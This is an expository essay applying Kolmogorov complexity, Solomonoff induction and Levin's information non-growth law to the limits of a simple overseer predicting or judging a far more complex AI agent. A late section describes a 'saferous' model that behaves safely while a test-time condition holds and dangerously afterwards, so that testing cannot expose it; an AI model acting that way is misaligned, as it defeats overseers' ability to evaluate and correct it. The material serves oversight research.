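# Information-theoretic limits on what a simple overseer can confidently believe about a complex agent

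## What is being asked, and the measures of information it uses

Algorithmic information theory is the branch of mathematics that measures the information in a single object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed the idea independently in the 1960s. The theory treats both programs and data as strings of bits, so it can measure an assessor and the system it assesses on the same scale. This makes it well suited to studying the oversight of AI, where a person, a test suite or a small model often has to assess a system far more complicated than itself. Simple counting arguments show that the assessor cannot reach some confident beliefs about such a system, but they do not rule out others.

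Suppose a reviewer's entire way of forming expectations would fit into a program of a million bits, about 125 kilobytes. The reviewer must decide whether to trust a model that no program shorter than a billion bits can reproduce. Both figures are invented, and the example depends on the size of the difference between them.

The agent is a program, or policy, that turns inputs into outputs. Formally, the overseer is a probability distribution P over everything the agent might do. The overseer is simple if a short program can calculate P. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) defines the complexity of a distribution this way. A test suite fits this definition of an overseer a little awkwardly, as a rule for turning passes and failures into a degree of confidence.

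The usual way to score such an overseer is log loss, which Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, defines as minus the logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to what happened. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. The loss is zero if the overseer was certain of the outcome, one bit if it gave the outcome a probability of 1/2, and ten bits if it gave a probability of 1/1,024. Losses add up over a sequence of predictions.

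### Three things the reviewer might believe

Suppose the model is about to rewrite a large piece of software. If the reviewer is confident of the exact text the model will produce, P puts nearly all its probability on one string.

The reviewer might instead be confident only that the text will have some property, such as that it will compile or that it will leave the payment records alone. P then puts nearly all its probability on the set of strings with that property. This set can be enormous, and the reviewer may have no idea which string in it will appear.

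Finally, the reviewer might believe that the model's judgement about what to change is better than the reviewer's own. A reviewer who believes this *endorses* the agent, and can do so without predicting what either of them will decide.

The claim that nobody can understand a mind more complex than their own could mean that a person cannot predict what such a mind will do, foresee how its actions will turn out, or tell whether its judgment is better than theirs. A surgeon's patient cannot predict the next cut, but expects the wound to heal and would much rather follow the surgeon's opinion than their own about where to cut. An argument that rules out one of these beliefs may not rule out the others.

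### Measuring one object at a time

Claude Shannon's information theory, the older and better known of the two, measures the average number of bits needed for a message from a source with known probabilities. It is of little use for a single object that did not come from a random draw. Kolmogorov (1968), in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, a translation of his 1965 paper, asked what it could mean to measure the information in *War and Peace*, since nobody can state the set of "possible novels" or the probability of each. Shen (2014), in *Algorithmic information theory*, makes the same point with Dostoevsky, who wrote at most sixteen novels. Four bits are enough to pick one of the sixteen, but it would be absurd to conclude that *The Brothers Karamazov* contains four bits of information. The reviewer likewise has one particular model to judge and no agreed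 distribution over possible models.

Kolmogorov's measure of information does not depend on a random draw. The **Kolmogorov complexity** of a string x, K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts, on some fixed universal computer (one that can simulate any other). The version that Grünwald and Vitányi use adds the rule that no valid program may be the beginning of a longer valid program, so the machine can always tell where a program ends.

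A string of a million zeros has very low complexity. The program that prints it needs only a fixed instruction to print zeros and the number one million. In the self-delimiting code that Grünwald and Vitányi use, a number n takes about log n + 2 log log n bits, or roughly 30 bits for a million. The first million binary digits of pi look very different, but their complexity is nearly as low, because a fixed program can calculate pi and the same 30 bits specify where it stops.

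The shortest program that prints a record of a million fair coin tosses is almost certainly about as long as the record, and amounts to a print command followed by the record itself. There are so few short programs that at most one in 2^100 of the strings a million bits long has a program 100 or more bits shorter than the string.

**Conditional complexity**, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. Let x be the million coin tosses. If y is the same record with heads and tails swapped, K(x|y) is tiny, since the program only has to swap them back. If y is the digits of pi, K(x|y) is still about a million bits.

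**Algorithmic mutual information** is the number of bits saved by describing two things together instead of separately:

I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y)

In an example from Kolmogorov, one table carries part of the information about another. The first is a long table of random decimal digits, and the second lists the last digit of each one's square. A 0 or a 5 in the second table determines the original digit, while a 1, 4, 6 or 9 leaves two candidates. For example, a 4 comes from either 2 or 8. Specifying an original digit takes about 3.32 bits, and the second table leaves an average of 0.8 bits in doubt, so it carries about 2.52 bits of information about each original digit.

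The old table carries the same amount of information about the new one, and this symmetry is general. The two amounts are equal up to a constant if "information in y about x" means K(x) minus the complexity of x given the *shortest program* for y. Shen's definition uses the complexity of x given y itself, and the two amounts can then differ by a term that grows with the logarithm of the length.

The **complexity gap** is the agent's complexity minus the overseer's, given whatever information the overseer already has. In the reviewer's case it is 999 million bits.

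### The choice of machine

All these quantities depend on the choice of universal computer, but only to a limited extent, which Grünwald and Vitányi explain with two programming languages. One can write a Java-to-LISP compiler in LISP, and adding it to any Java program gives a LISP program that is longer by a fixed amount. The same works in the other direction. A string's complexity in LISP and its complexity in Java therefore never differ by more than a constant, which depends on the two compilers and not on the string.

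Kolmogorov expected the constant to be hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, for reasonable choices of machine, and thought that small enough to treat the complexity of *War and Peace* as well defined. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) warns that in practice the constant can be arbitrarily large. Both are right, and how much the constant matters depends on the gap being measured. A few thousand bits are negligible when the gap is 999 million bits, but exceed a gap of 500. Shen points out that anyone can design a language in which the one-bit program "0" prints a string of their choice. If that string is the reviewer's billion-bit model, the model has a complexity of one bit in that language.

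A reviewer with the model's weights on disk is in almost exactly the position of someone using the rigged language, since a short command loads the file. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) makes the dependence on the language explicit. It measures complexity from an *information vantage point*, meaning everything an observer can already consult, and counts only the further bits needed to identify an object. To identify *Hamlet*, for example, one reader needs the full text. A reader with decompression software needs only the compressed file, a reader with an internet connection needs a one-line download command, and a reader who knows the play by heart needs only the words "Text of Hamlet".

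Programming languages are among the things an observer can consult, so a disagreement over the right machine is mostly a disagreement about what the observer can access. This helps, because people can check what access an oversight arrangement provides. A figure for the gap is therefore incomplete unless it states what the observer can access. The figure of 999 million bits applies to a reviewer who does not have the model's code or weights to hand. The broader search for a "natural" machine, which Hutter posed as a problem in 2009, continues. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers what it calls a partial answer.

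### Why nobody can compute K

No program can calculate K(x) for every x. The proof resembles Berry's paradox, in which the phrase "the smallest positive integer not describable in twelve or fewer English words" describes that integer in twelve words. Suppose a 50,000-bit program could return the complexity of any string. A slightly longer program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. But no program of a million bits or fewer can print that string, so the 50,000-bit program cannot exist. Shane Legg's theorems about proving that a complex predictor is a good one use related arguments.

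Any compression program gives an upper bound on K, because the compressed file together with the decompressor is a program for the original. But Shen notes that K has no non-trivial computable lower bounds. Failing to compress a file doesn't show that its complexity is high. An ordinary file compressor makes no progress on the digits of pi, for example, even though their complexity is tiny. The reviewer can therefore establish an upper bound on the model's complexity by compressing its weights. The example assumes that the model really needs a billion bits, which no general method could confirm.

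K also does not account for running time, and Kolmogorov listed this as a disadvantage. Some objects have very short programs that would take, in his words, a "thoroughly unreal duration" to finish.

### Complexity is not skill

"A billion bits" measures the model's complexity, not how clever it is. A device that prints a billion recorded coin tosses is as complex as the model but can do nothing else. Shen notes more generally that random noise has high complexity but contains no information in the everyday sense. Ebtekar and colleagues give a software example. Attaching an endless supply of random bits to the source code of a prediction algorithm makes its complexity infinite, while its mutual information with the data it has to predict stays small.

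A capable agent need not be complex, either. A short program that searched every line of chess to the end would play perfectly, although the search would take too long to be practical. A complex agent can also behave simply on a given occasion, as when a billion-bit model answers "yes".

An agent's usefulness or danger depends more on the mutual information between the agent and the part of the world it acts on than on the agent's total complexity. Kolmogorov gave the example of a map, which conveys a good deal about a region of the earth's surface, although the fine structure of its paper and ink conveys nothing about that region. An overseer who faces a large complexity gap cannot determine from its size alone how much of it is information about the world and how much is irrelevant detail.

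### Where the question comes from

The theory began with prediction. Solomonoff circulated a manuscript called "An Inductive Inference Machine" at the 1956 Dartmouth conference on artificial intelligence. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, proposed giving each sequence of symbols a prior probability based on the lengths of the programs that make a universal machine produce it. Sequences with short programs start out more likely. The paper had few rigorous results, according to its abstract. Leonid Levin, Kolmogorov's student, supplied the rigour around 1970, and the link he proved between probability and program length is now called the coding theorem. Levin (1974), in *Laws of Information Conservation (Nongrowth) and Aspects of the Foundation of Probability*, then examined whether processing can increase the information one object contains about another.

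Kolmogorov measured information by the length of a description, but he saw that someone who predicts a text well needs fewer bits to describe it. His colleagues at Moscow State University had people guess how passages of literature continued. This gave upper estimates of the text's complexity, given what each guesser already knew, of 0.9 to 1.4 bits per character. One guesser, N. G. Rychkov, was unusually successful.

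The application to overseers and agents is much more recent, and work on it is scattered. Some of the interest comes from agent foundations, the part of AI alignment research that studies idealised agents mathematically. Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo whose advisers include Hutter, lists several of its intuitions as one-line lessons in *Cognitive Tech from Algorithmic Information Theory*. He warns that many of them are not direct translations of theorems. One is that a strong predictive model is easier to build than to understand. Another is that "Understanding an opponent perfectly requires greater intelligence or something in common."

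The line "Knowledge looks like noise from outside" comes closest to describing the reviewer's predicament. Its heading alludes to Chaitin's number, whose binary digits encode which programs eventually halt. Those digits contain a vast store of mathematical knowledge, yet they pass every computable test for randomness. The line is right about exact outputs, since the reviewer has to treat anything they cannot compress in the model's work as chance, but it goes too far about everything else. One reader of the post made a similar objection, writing that outsiders meet unfamiliar knowledge across a "thick interface", where a glimpse of it can suggest new hypotheses, and that they can often tell it is about *something* long before they can follow it.

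## Why a simple overseer cannot predict a complex agent's exact output

A simple overseer cannot give high probability to the exact text an agent produces if that text has no short description. Kolmogorov pointed out that good predictions make for short descriptions, so if a simple overseer had given the text high probability, we could use the overseer's expectations to describe the text briefly.

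The easiest case is an overseer with a shortlist. Suppose the overseer has narrowed the agent's possible outputs to a list A, considers them all equally likely, and is right that the real output x is among them. A program can then produce x by generating the list and picking the entry at a given position. Generating the list takes K(A) bits, and stating the position takes log |A| bits, where |A| is the number of entries. So

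K(x) ≤ K(A) + log |A| + O(1)

The O(1) is a fixed number of bits, independent of x and A, that covers the instructions for joining the two parts. The proof is an exercise in Bédard's (2025) *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*. If x has a complexity of a million bits and the overseer's method of drawing up the list takes 1,000 bits to describe, a list that includes x must have at least about 2^999,000 entries.

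### From probabilities to code lengths

Most overseers will think some outputs are more likely than others. To extend the argument to these overseers, we need a code that gives shorter codewords to more likely outputs.

Bédard's example is a race between eight horses. The first four have chances of winning of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and the other four have a chance of 1/64 each. Someone reporting the winners of many such races could number the horses and send three bits per race. They could instead send 0 for the favourite, 10, 110 and 1110 for the next three, and a six-bit codeword beginning with 1111 for each outsider, which averages two bits per race. No codeword is the beginning of another, and each codeword's length is exactly minus the base-2 logarithm of the horse's probability.

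Kraft's inequality shows that this works for any probabilities. Each codeword of length l corresponds to a stretch of the line from 0 to 1, made up of the numbers whose binary digits begin with that codeword. The stretch has width 2^−l. Two stretches overlap only if one codeword begins the other, which a valid code doesn't allow, so the widths add up to at most 1. Conversely, any set of lengths whose widths add up to at most 1 gives a valid code. Since an overseer's probabilities add up to 1, some valid code gives each output x a codeword of −log P(x) bits, rounded up to a whole number. Apart from the rounding, this length is the overseer's log loss on x.

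A program can now print x from three pieces: some fixed decoding instructions, the shortest program for P, and the codeword for x. It uses P to rebuild the code and then looks up the codeword. This gives the coding bound:

K(x) ≤ K(P) − log P(x) + O(1)

The literature mostly uses this inequality to put a ceiling on complexity. Solving it for P(x) puts a ceiling on the overseer's confidence:

P(x) ≤ 2^(K(P) − K(x) + O(1))

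The highest probability the overseer can assign to an output halves with each bit by which the output's complexity exceeds the overseer's. K(x) is the output's complexity, not the agent's. A deterministic agent's output cannot be more complex than the agent and its input together, but it can be far simpler.

### What Levin's coding theorem adds

The derivation assumed that a program can calculate P. An overseer with unlimited time might instead consider every program that could have produced the output, including ones that may never finish. Levin's coding theorem covers this case.

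Feed a universal machine with fair coin tosses, and let m(x) be the probability that it prints x and halts. A program of length l comes up with probability 2^−l, so m(x) is the sum of 2^−l over all the programs that print x. The theorem is that

K(x) = −log m(x) + O(1)

*Algorithmic Theories of Everything* also points to independent work by Chaitin, who gave some of the credit to Nicholas Pippenger.

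The shortest program for x contributes 2^−K(x) to the sum on its own, so m(x) is at least that large. It is harder to prove that m(x) cannot be much larger. This means that if a string is quite probable because a vast number of long programs print it, it must also have a short program. For example, 2^50 programs of 100 bits each contribute as much as a single program of 50 bits, so the theorem implies that a string printed by all of them also has a program within a constant of 50 bits.

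The proof cannot use a codebook written out in advance, because m is uncomputable. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) instead uses estimates of m that only ever rise. Each time the estimate for a string x passes a new power of two, the procedure assigns x a fresh stretch of the line, half as wide as that power. Each new stretch for x is twice as wide as the one before, so their total width is no more than twice that of the last. This keeps the total below m(x), so the line never runs out. A decoder can repeat the assignments until it reaches the stretch that a codeword points to. The resulting codeword for x is at most four bits longer than −log m(x).

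The hard direction means that an overseer cannot get around the bound by considering more explanations. An overseer who used m as their P would weigh every possible explanation of the agent's behaviour, and that P would have a very short description. Up to a constant factor, no overseer's P can assign any output more than 2^K(P) times the probability that m assigns it. But if x has a complexity of a million bits, m(x) is still only about 2^−1,000,000. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) accordingly states the coding bound for any P that a program can approximate from below, not only for those it can calculate.

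Probability and program length match this closely only for finite outputs from programs that halt. Péter Gács showed that the match is looser than Levin had conjectured for machines that write an endless stream. The discrepancy is at most about the complexity of the output's length, which is roughly 20 bits for an output of 10,000 bits.

### Ten thousand questions

Suppose an agent answers 10,000 yes/no questions and its answers are incompressible given the questions. The shortest program that prints the answers, with the questions as input, is then about 10,000 bits long. Suppose also that the overseer can read the questions and can be described in 1,000 bits. By the coding bound, ignoring constants, the overseer's total log loss is at least 9,000 bits, which averages to at least 0.9 bits per question. The geometric mean of the probabilities it assigns to the agent's answers is therefore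 at most 2^−0.9, or about 0.54, compared with 0.5 for an overseer that always gives yes and no equal probability.

The 9,000 bits still apply if the overseer learns each answer and revises their expectations before predicting the next. As Sterkenburg shows, the losses on the individual answers add up to exactly minus the logarithm of the probability the overseer gives to the whole sequence.

The simplest way to reach the limit is to memorise 1,000 of the answers. The overseer loses nothing on those and one bit on each of the other 9,000. If it guesses the rest by tossing a coin, it will get about 5,500 of the 10,000 right.

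The overseer can guess more than 54% of the answers correctly, because 0.54 is not a hit rate. Shannon's theory of lossy compression shows that there is a set of about 2^1,000 answer sheets such that every possible record of 10,000 answers matches at least one sheet on about 68% of the questions. An overseer could use its 1,000 bits to specify the matching sheet and then assign a probability of 0.68 to each answer on it. The total loss would again be 9,000 bits, but about 6,800 guesses would be right. However, someone who already knew the agent's answers would have to choose the sheet.

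K(P) counts everything in the overseer's description, including information unrelated to the agent. If the overseer is given a 20,000-bit railway timetable, it becomes more complex than the answers, and the coding bound no longer rules anything out. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a sharper result. A predictor can beat the universal mixture, an idealised predictor that weighs up every program, by at most the number of bits its code shares with the data. The mixture would lose about 10,000 bits on these answers, and adding an unrelated timetable would not help the overseer do any better.

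### Where the bound has no force

Any single yes/no answer has a complexity of only a few bits, so the coding bound does not stop a simple overseer from being certain of the correct answer. The bound is also informative only if its unspecified constant is small compared with the gap. If the constant is hundreds of bits, as Kolmogorov expected, the bound applies only to long outputs or long records of short ones. The bound does not apply directly to simple facts about a long output, such as whether a program compiles.

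The bound also doesn't stop an overseer with a short description from being confident and wrong, since it limits only the probability the overseer gives to what actually happens. Suppose the overseer gives "yes" a probability of 0.999 on each of the 10,000 questions, and half the answers turn out to be "no". Each "no" adds almost 10 bits of loss, for a total of about 49,800 bits. Giving "yes" and "no" equal probability on every question would have led to a loss of only 10,000 bits.

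The overseer can at least detect this kind of mistake afterwards. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* shows that, for any distribution P, the probability under P that an output x has a description more than k bits shorter than −log P(x) is at most 2^−k. Copying out the answers takes about 10,000 bits, 39,800 fewer than the overseer's loss, −log P(x). If P were right, the chance of such a short description would be at most 2^−39,800, so the overseer has strong reason to reject P.

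The bound also vanishes if the overseer has the agent's code and unlimited time, because a short instruction to run the code on the questions then produces all 10,000 answers.

### Agents that make random choices

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a high log loss may reflect that randomness rather than the overseer's ignorance of the agent. If an agent tosses a fair coin for each of the 10,000 questions, its answers will almost certainly be incompressible, and the overseer's loss will again be at least 9,000 bits. But an overseer who knows that the agent is tossing coins has nothing more to learn about it, and even the agent could not have predicted its answers any better.

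The fair measure is the excess loss, which is the overseer's loss minus the loss from predicting with the agent's own probabilities. If μ is the agent's distribution and P is the overseer's, the excess loss on output x is log μ(x) − log P(x). On average, the overseer's loss is the entropy of μ (the average loss from predicting with μ itself) plus the divergence of P from μ. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) uses this decomposition for trained models. The divergence is never negative, so no overseer can have a lower average loss than the agent's own probabilities would. For the coin-tossing agent, an overseer who gives every answer probability 1/2 has zero excess loss.

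Suppose an agent has a preferred answer to each question, the list of preferences is incompressible, and the agent gives its preferred answer 90% of the time. Its answers are still incompressible, so a 1,000-bit overseer loses at least 9,000 bits. Predicting with the agent's own probabilities would lose about 4,690 bits. The overseer's excess loss is therefore at least 4,310 bits, or 0.43 per question, and it comes from not knowing the agent.

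Subtracting the agent's own loss from both sides of the coding bound gives the general rule. Up to a constant, the excess is at least

K(x) + log μ(x) − K(P)

The first two terms measure how much more complex the output is than the agent's random choices alone would make it. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* shows that the average complexity of an output lies between the entropy of μ and that entropy plus K(μ), again up to a constant. The average excess that this argument can establish is therefore at most K(μ) − K(P), the complexity gap. It can reach that maximum only if the outputs reveal everything there is to describe in the agent.

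### Learning the agent by watching it

An overseer can also learn. In 1978 Solomonoff proved a result about the universal mixture, M, that works as a converse to the coding bound. M combines every distribution that a program can approximate from below. According to Grünwald and Vitányi, that family includes every distribution with computable parameters that anyone has ever considered. Each distribution ν starts with a weight of 2^−K(ν), and the weights shift towards the distributions that predict well.

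The proof takes one line. The agent's distribution μ is one ingredient of the mixture, and the others can only add to the total, so M(x) ≥ 2^−K(μ) μ(x). Taking logarithms gives

−log M(x) ≤ −log μ(x) + K(μ)

The mixture's total excess loss therefore never exceeds K(μ) bits, whatever the agent does and however long it continues. *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* gets the same total by adding the excess loss from each step. The excess loss on each answer is the logarithm of a ratio of two probabilities. Adding the logarithms multiplies the ratios, and the product is the ratio for the whole record.

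If the agent is deterministic, this limits the number of wrong guesses. The mixture guesses wrongly only when it has given the right answer a probability of at most 1/2, so each wrong guess adds at least one bit to its loss. With a billion-bit agent, it can make at most about a billion wrong guesses. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a slightly looser limit of 1.4 times the length of the agent's program. Chernov and colleagues argue that a limit of this order is the best one can expect, because the overseer can learn at most one bit from a yes/no answer.

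For an agent that makes random choices, *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) shows that the expected sum of squared differences between the mixture's probabilities and the agent's is at most about 0.69 K(μ). This is an average over the agent's random choices, so an unlucky run could exceed it. The crudest method of getting a bound that holds with 99% confidence multiplies this one by 100. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) improves on this with a multiplier that grows only with the logarithm of the odds demanded.

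These guarantees are strong if the agent is simple. For a billion-bit agent, they still hold if the overseer learns nothing useful from the first billion answers, which would take almost 32 years to collect at one question a second. The mixture will usually do better, since it also contains simple distributions that capture part of the agent's behaviour, but the bound doesn't guarantee this.

A limit on the total error also leaves open when the errors occur. An agent might follow a simple rule for its first million answers and then switch to behaviour that takes a billion bits to describe. By the millionth answer, the mixture predicts the agent almost perfectly. Chernov and colleagues give a more suitable bound for this case. Once the overseer has seen a record x, its future excess loss is at most K(μ|x) plus the complexity of the record's length, up to a constant. A million answers that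 follow a simple rule contain almost no information about the behaviour after the switch, so K(μ|x) is still about a billion bits, and the record has hardly reduced the errors that may still come.

The same bound can also be much better than Solomonoff's. In another of the paper's examples, the observations are copies of a random-looking colour image of 512 by 512 pixels. The image has a complexity of about 6.3 million bits, so Solomonoff's bound allows millions of errors. But the first copy contains everything there is to learn, so the mixture should make very few errors after that. How fast an overseer can catch up therefore depends on how much the agent's behaviour reveals, not just on how much behaviour there is.

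No computer can run the universal mixture exactly, and learners that a computer can run face further limits. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* extends the guarantee to a trained model that diverges from the mixture by at most η bits. Ignoring constants, the total squared error is then at most about 1.1 times K(μ) + η·2^K(μ). The second term grows exponentially with K(μ), so for a 40-bit agent, a divergence of a millionth of a bit raises the permitted error above a million. A billion-bit agent has so little weight in the mixture that a model can leave it out and still be an excellent approximation overall. The paper describes its guarantee as tight, so a better proof is unlikely to improve the guarantee in the worst case.

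When an overseer succeeds in learning to predict the agent, it becomes more complex. The mixture has a short description before it receives any data, but its later predictions also depend on the data it has recorded, so a full description must include the part of that record its predictions use. With the 10,000 incompressible answers, the earlier ones give almost no help in predicting the later ones, and an overseer who starts with none of them will lose about 10,000 bits the first time through. If the agent then answers the same questions in the same way, an overseer who took notes can predict every answer. The coding bound still holds, because the overseer's description now includes 10,000 bits of notes.

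## Why computation alone gives the overseer no new information about the agent

An overseer can learn to predict an agent by observing it. Suppose instead that the observations have stopped, and a reviewer spends a year working out what the model will do from existing test results and background knowledge. Levin (2026) proved a law that covers this case in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, which first appeared in 1984. Whatever method the reviewer uses, we cannot expect their conclusions to contain more information about the model than the test results and background knowledge already did.

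### Thinking longer about the same evidence

Let x be everything the overseer has to go on, let y be the agent, and let f be the procedure that turns x into conclusions. The law of information non-growth is then

I(f(x):y) ≤ I(x:y) + K(f) + O(1)

where K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f. Epstein (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Information Between Probabilities*, gives the law in this form and credits it to Levin.

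The proof starts from the fact that discarding evidence cannot add information. Suppose the overseer has two pieces of evidence, a and b. One way to describe a, b and the agent together is to describe a, then add the bits that lead from a to y and the bits that lead from a to b. This takes K(a) bits, plus K(a,y) − K(a), plus K(a,b) − K(a). So, up to a constant,

K(a,b,y) ≤ K(a,y) + K(a,b) − K(a)

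Substituting this into the definition of mutual information gives I(a:y) ≤ I((a,b):y). If a is the overseer's conclusions and b is the evidence behind them, the conclusions alone cannot contain more information about the agent than the conclusions and evidence together. The program for f can compute the conclusions from the evidence, so the two together contain at most K(f) bits more than the evidence alone.

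The bits needed to get from a to y must be counted from the shortest program for a, not from a itself. Kolmogorov's 1965 definition of information counts them from a itself, so the law fails for it even when f only cuts its input in half, as *Forbidden Information* points out. The two definitions differ by a logarithmic term, which for a billion-bit model is some small multiple of 30 bits.

Running time does not appear in the inequality, so it holds whether f takes a second or a million years. The inequality includes K(f) because a procedure can itself contain information about the agent. For example, f might ignore the evidence and print the agent's weights. But a reviewer cannot come up with such a procedure just by thinking. If we count the reviewer's methods as part of x, then f is only the instruction to apply those methods to the rest of x, and K(f) is a small constant. K(f) matters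 when the reviewer gets a method from outside. An analysis tool with a 50,000-bit program can give the reviewer at most 50,000 bits of information about the model.

English, in *Optimization Is Easy and Learning Is Hard In the Typical Function*, derived the same limit for programs that learn or search. He considered functions that assign a 32-bit value to every 32-bit number. A full table of such a function takes about 137 billion bits, and almost none of these tables can be compressed by even 0.1%. A short program that guesses each value in a typical table before reading it will be right about once in four billion guesses, because the values it has read carry almost no information about the next one. To guess them all correctly, the program would have to be about as complex as the table. Finding a *high* value in the same table is easy and requires no information about that particular table,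 because high values are as common as low ones and evenly spread, so a few random samples are enough to find one.

### Guessing at random

The reviewer might hope to get lucky. Suppose they toss coins to produce a guess z, using a sampling procedure P that may depend on the evidence x. Vereshchagin (2019), in *Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin's notion of mutual information of 1974*, gives Levin's randomised law as

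E[2^I((x,z):y)] ≤ 2^(I(x:y) + c)

where E is the average over the coin tosses and c depends on the sampling procedure but not on x or y. A quantity that is never negative can exceed its average by a factor of 2^k with a probability of at most 2^−k. The chance of gaining more than c + k bits about the agent is therefore at most 2^−k.

For the proof, we can use the coding theorem to turn complexities into probabilities. Up to a constant factor, 2^I(x:y) is m(x,y)/(m(x)m(y)), where m is the probability that a universal machine fed with coin tosses prints the strings in question. The average on the left of the law is then the sum, over every possible guess z, of

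P(z) × m(x,z,y) / (m(x,z) m(y))

The machine can print x and z by printing x and then sampling z from it, so m(x,z) is at least m(x)P(z), up to a constant factor. Replacing m(x,z) with this smaller quantity cancels P(z) and leaves the sum of m(x,z,y) over all z, divided by m(x)m(y). That sum is at most about m(x,y), because any program that prints all three strings can be changed to leave out z. The average is therefore at most a constant times m(x,y)/(m(x)m(y)), as the law requires.

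The limit is about as tight as it could be. An overseer who guesses the first 20 of the agent's 10,000 incompressible answers by tossing coins has about a one in a million chance of getting them all right, and would then have 20 bits of information about the agent. But the overseer would not know that the guess was right. They could write out all 2^20 possibilities to be sure of including the right one, but that list has a very short description and contains no information about the agent. Ebtekar and colleagues make the same point with Borges's Library of Babel, which holds every possible 410-page book, so that directions to a particular book would be as complex as its text. To pick out the right guess, the overseer has to observe the agent's answers and compare the guesses with them.

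Epstein extends the law from strings to probability distributions, so it applies to the overseer, which we are treating as one. Passing a distribution through any computable random process cannot increase its information about another distribution by more than a constant. He also shows that a computable distribution's information about anything else is at most its own complexity, again up to a constant. A million-bit reviewer can therefore hold no more than about a million bits of information about the billion-bit model, however they process those bits.

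### Computations that never finish

The law covers only procedures that finish. Vereshchagin describes one that never finishes and appears to create information from nothing. It starts with a number n, runs every program of up to n bits in parallel, and adds each result to a list as soon as it appears. Eventually every program that will ever halt has done so, and the list is complete, with a complexity of at least about n bits. If n is a million, the procedure has turned a 20-bit number into a list with a complexity of about a million bits.

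But nobody can tell when the list is complete, because some programs are still running and might halt later. To stop at the right moment, an overseer would need to know how long to wait, and a description of that waiting time contains the missing information.

These waiting times are also too long for any reviewer to gain information this way in a year. As Ebtekar and colleagues explain, they grow faster than any function a program can compute. Among machines with five internal states, the slowest to halt takes 47,176,870 steps. Researchers have found a six-state machine that takes so many steps to halt that the number of atoms in the universe multiplied by the number of femtoseconds since the Big Bang is negligible by comparison.

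Thinking may still greatly increase the information that an overseer with limited time can use. The measure doesn't reflect this increase because it counts everything x implies as information the overseer already has, even if working it out would take centuries.

### The best predictor from a given vantage point

The law limits how much information any amount of thought can add. Ebtekar and colleagues also ask how well the best possible thinker could predict from a given starting point. They take Solomonoff's universal mixture and give every program in it access to an information vantage point, q, such as a snapshot of a computer's disks and the entire Web. The resulting mixture, M^q, gives a sequence x the probability that a random program with access to q will print x.

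Programs now count as short if they are short *given q*. The command that downloads *Hamlet*, for example, has 28 characters, or 224 bits, while the play runs to more than a million bits. The command works only because the play is already accessible. If an agent recited *Hamlet*, a mixture with internet access would lose a few hundred bits predicting the whole play, while one without access could lose hundreds of thousands. Similarly, a short program can fetch a programming language, several datasets and a pretrained model, and combine them into a modern predictor.

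Now suppose that a rival predictor, with code p, does better than M^q. Let MI^q(p:x) be the number of bits by which the mixture's log loss on x would fall if its programs could consult p as well as q. If L stands for log loss, the main theorem is

L(M^q, x) − L(p, x) ≤ MI^q(p:x) − MI^p(q:x) + O(1)

The proof compares both the rival and M^q with M^p. A mixture with access to p can run it, so M^p's loss exceeds the rival's by at most a constant. Giving M^q access to p would reduce its loss by MI^q(p:x), and giving M^p access to q would reduce its loss by MI^p(q:x). Both mixtures would then have access to the same information and have the same loss, up to a constant, so the difference between their original losses is the difference between these two reductions.

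Suppose the rival's code contains 3,000 of the agent's 10,000 incompressible answers, and the reviewer's vantage point contains 1,000 others. Ignoring constants, the theorem limits the rival's lead over the mixture to 2,000 bits. The rival's loss is at least 7,000 bits and the mixture's is about 9,000, so the lead can reach that limit but not exceed it.

Ebtekar and colleagues model the reviewer's attempt to build such a rival as a program of r bits that can consult q and toss coins. A version of Levin's randomised law then implies that the chance of this program producing code with more than r + k bits of new information about the data is at most 2^−k, up to a constant factor. If an algorithm can describe every physical process, including those in an engineer's brain, the same limit applies to her. She can give an AI system everything she knows, and some of it may turn out to be useful,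 but she cannot create information about data that is independent of everything she has access to.

They give the example of a learner in 1960 that, with unlimited computation, might find the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. "Perhaps even Plato" could have done so, they write. But no amount of computation in 1960 would have revealed later fashions in art and politics, or the data from telescopes that nobody had built yet. Similarly, an overseer with enough time can work out the parts of the agent that follow from general principles, but not the parts that come from private training data or random seeds.

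### More thought or more evidence

The mixture M^q can help distinguish whether an overseer needs more computation or more information. Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that uses water in the background to tell water birds from land birds. If M^q would avoid this mistake with the same training data, a better algorithm might too; otherwise, the problem is in the data.

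A reviewer with a perfect set of test results still lacks the information to tell whether the model will be safe in use. Some condition E might hold throughout testing but not once the model is in use. Ebtekar and colleagues call a model "saferous" if it is safe while E holds and dangerous otherwise. The test results fit a saferous model exactly as well as a safe one, so analyzing them for longer cannot distinguish the two.

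The hypotheses do differ in their initial weights. If the unsafe model takes ten more bits to describe than the safe one, the mixture starts with odds of about a thousand to one against it. Every test that both models would pass leaves those odds unchanged. The number of extra bits depends on the vantage point, and a condition such as "the release date has not arrived" can be very short. The reviewer needs a test in which E does not hold, or some other kind of evidence.

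As a standard for real overseers, the mixture has two drawbacks. The simplest way to approximate it takes time exponential in the length of the programs it has to compete with. The theorem also applies only to log loss, which lets a predictor hedge, while a reviewer often has to answer yes or no. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a sequence for which the mixture's preferred guess is wrong every time. One of the two rules "always yes" and "always no" would be right at least half the time on that sequence, although neither contains any information about it. They doubt that such a sequence would occur naturally, because constructing it requires something no program can compute, but they leave a general bound on the number of wrong guesses to future work.

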